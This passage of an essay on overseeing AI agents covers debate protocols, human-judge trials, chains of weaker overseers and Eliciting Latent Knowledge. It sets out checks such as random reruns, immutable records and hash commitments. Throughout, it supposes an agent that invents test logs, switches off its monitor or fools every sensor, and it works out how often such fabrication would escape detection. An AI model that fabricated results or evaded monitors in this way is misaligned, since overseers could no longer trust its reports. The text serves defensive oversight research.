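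An honest Alice can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't change the conclusion much. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be flawed to reverse the majority, so the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most four times the chance that any given study among them is flawed.

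The safety test is much less stable. The log records two failures in 500 trials, and five would fail the model. If the argument has one part per trial, misreading three of the 498 passes as failures would reverse the verdict, so the chance of a wrong verdict could be as much as 166 times the chance of misreading any one pass. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so an honest agent might be unable to prove a genuine pass with an argument of this kind.

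The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many debates, not to each verdict. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. According to AISI's research agenda, nobody has yet tested the protocol empirically, and more recent human debate trials haven't used cross-examination either.

Prover-estimator debate still needs true evidence. The last step compares Bob's probability with a person's judgement. If an invented log convinces that person that trial 212 took place, training will reward Bob for predicting that belief.

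### Trials with human judges

Most trials compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer in two of these trials.

| Trial | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, human debaters and advisers | 84% | 74% |
| 2023, AI debaters and advisers | 78% | 80% |
| 2026 | 58% (41% beforehand) | 49% (51% beforehand) |

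*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read in full. The judges relied on what the debaters told them and quoted from the story. Debate clearly helped when people argued but not when AI systems did, perhaps because the AI debaters of the time were poor at answering their opponents' points. None of the debaters could rewrite the story, so the study didn't test fabricated evidence.

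The 2026 results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which recorded the judges' opinions before and after the debate. This shows whether debate changed their minds or they already knew the answer. The improvement of 16 percentage points was statistically significant, but the debate group began ten points below the consultancy group, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 51% to 58%, was far from statistically significant.

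In a third trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges correctly judged 70.1% of disputed factual claims after a debate. AI judges given human personas reached 78.5%.

Consultancy is a weak baseline in many of these experiments because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in human consultancies made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force the adviser to defend a wrong answer, but it studies how to produce training rewards, not how to help people.

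### Overseers weaker than the system they check

If no trusted AI is as capable as the agent, a company might use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work. They had models of different abilities play four games between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They used the results to calculate the chance that the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the first guard.

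| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

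Longer chains have smaller gaps between neighbours, but every link has to work. Five links that each work 90% of the time all work together only 59% of the time. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but an invented log that fools the first checker could fool every later one, since none of them would have better evidence.

More encouragingly, stronger models were better at writing hidden changes that worked, but those changes were no harder to detect. But Engels and colleagues note that the hidden changes were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

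### When every sensor has been deceived

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the worst case for an overseer. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the owner still sees a diamond. The owner could add more cameras and other sensors, but a capable enough AI might find a plan that falsifies all their readings.

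The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, so the owner could try to train it to answer questions truthfully. But the owner can check its answers only when the owner knows the truth. In those cases, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe, so training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when the cameras are wrong, which is when the owner most needs a truthful answer.

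Adding AI helpers doesn't solve this problem if they all watch the same screens. In a debate, one side could say the diamond is gone, but the other would point to the picture of it on the screen, and the judge couldn't tell which was lying.

In the vault thought experiment, nobody can open the door. But the overseer of the safety test can usually check the results by repeating some of the trials on a separate machine. Some claims about AI are more like the sealed vault, such as a prediction of how a model will behave once millions of people use it.

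### External checks that could anchor the process

A person can settle questions about the world only if they can check some of the claims against evidence the AI didn't supply. Even one such check adds a lot. If eight AI helpers have a 30% chance of noticing a fabrication, but all notice it or all miss it together, adding an independent check with a 50% chance raises the chance of detection to 65%.

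The person may also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first happens 10% of the time and the second 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time.

People could rerun a random sample of the trials with a test program that the agent didn't write. Fifty trials would take about eight hours of machine time. If the model switches off its monitor 10% of the time, the sample is almost certain to include at least one failure. If the true rate is 2%, twice the limit, there is a 36% chance that all fifty trials will pass. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 trials with no failures, which would take about fifty hours, or 60%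 of the time the original test took. A small rerun can therefore expose a large lie about the failure rate but may miss a small one.

A company could instead pick one report in 20 at random and rerun all the work behind it. An agent that fabricated 14 reports would then have about an even chance of getting caught, but one that fabricated a single report would escape 95% of the time. Random selection is therefore a poor safeguard for a report that decides whether the company releases a model.

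Records that the agent can't edit cost less per report because the company sets up the recording system once. It still has to pay for storage, restrict the agents' access and find time to read the records. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists "decoupled evidence" as one of five design principles for AI agents and warns that people may accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence. The recorder should take its data directly from the machines that run the trials. If it copies what the agent submits, it will store a log even if the agent invented it. Even a genuine record of machine activity, like the cloud provider's bill, may not show which test the machines ran.

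The overseer can also make the agent commit to its results before it learns which ones the overseer will check. The agent submits the full log or a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the log. The overseer then picks trials at random and compares their log entries with recordings from a separate server. If the agent invented 50 of the 500 results, a check of 30 trials has a 96% chance of including at least one invented result. If the overseer announced the 30 trials beforehand, the agent could run those honestly and invent others.

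This check takes little computing time, but it requires a strict order of events and separate recordings. Without those recordings, a commitment only stops the agent from changing its story later. The check can also miss a few important changes. If the agent turned ten failures into passes, a check of 30 trials would miss all ten 54% of the time.

Tests with known answers measure how reliable the agent and its checkers are. The company could alter a model so that it switches off its monitor in 5% of trials, then see whether the agent reports that the model failed. It could also slip folders with invented logs into the helpers' or human reviewers' work, which might help keep the reviewers alert. FindTheFlaws provides similar material for testing critics, with long solutions in fields such as medicine and coding in which experts have marked the errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using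 a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

Each good test of this kind takes expert time, and the company needs many of them. An agent would have to report honestly in 59 tests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that it fabricates less than 5% of the time. Even then, the result applies only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from real work. The staff will also tend to plant faults they have already thought of.

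AI helpers can make all these checks more efficient by reading every record and suggesting which trials to rerun. But if the helpers choose every trial to rerun, an agent that can predict their choices can fabricate results in the others. The overseer should choose some of the trials at random, using a method that neither the agent nor the helpers can influence.
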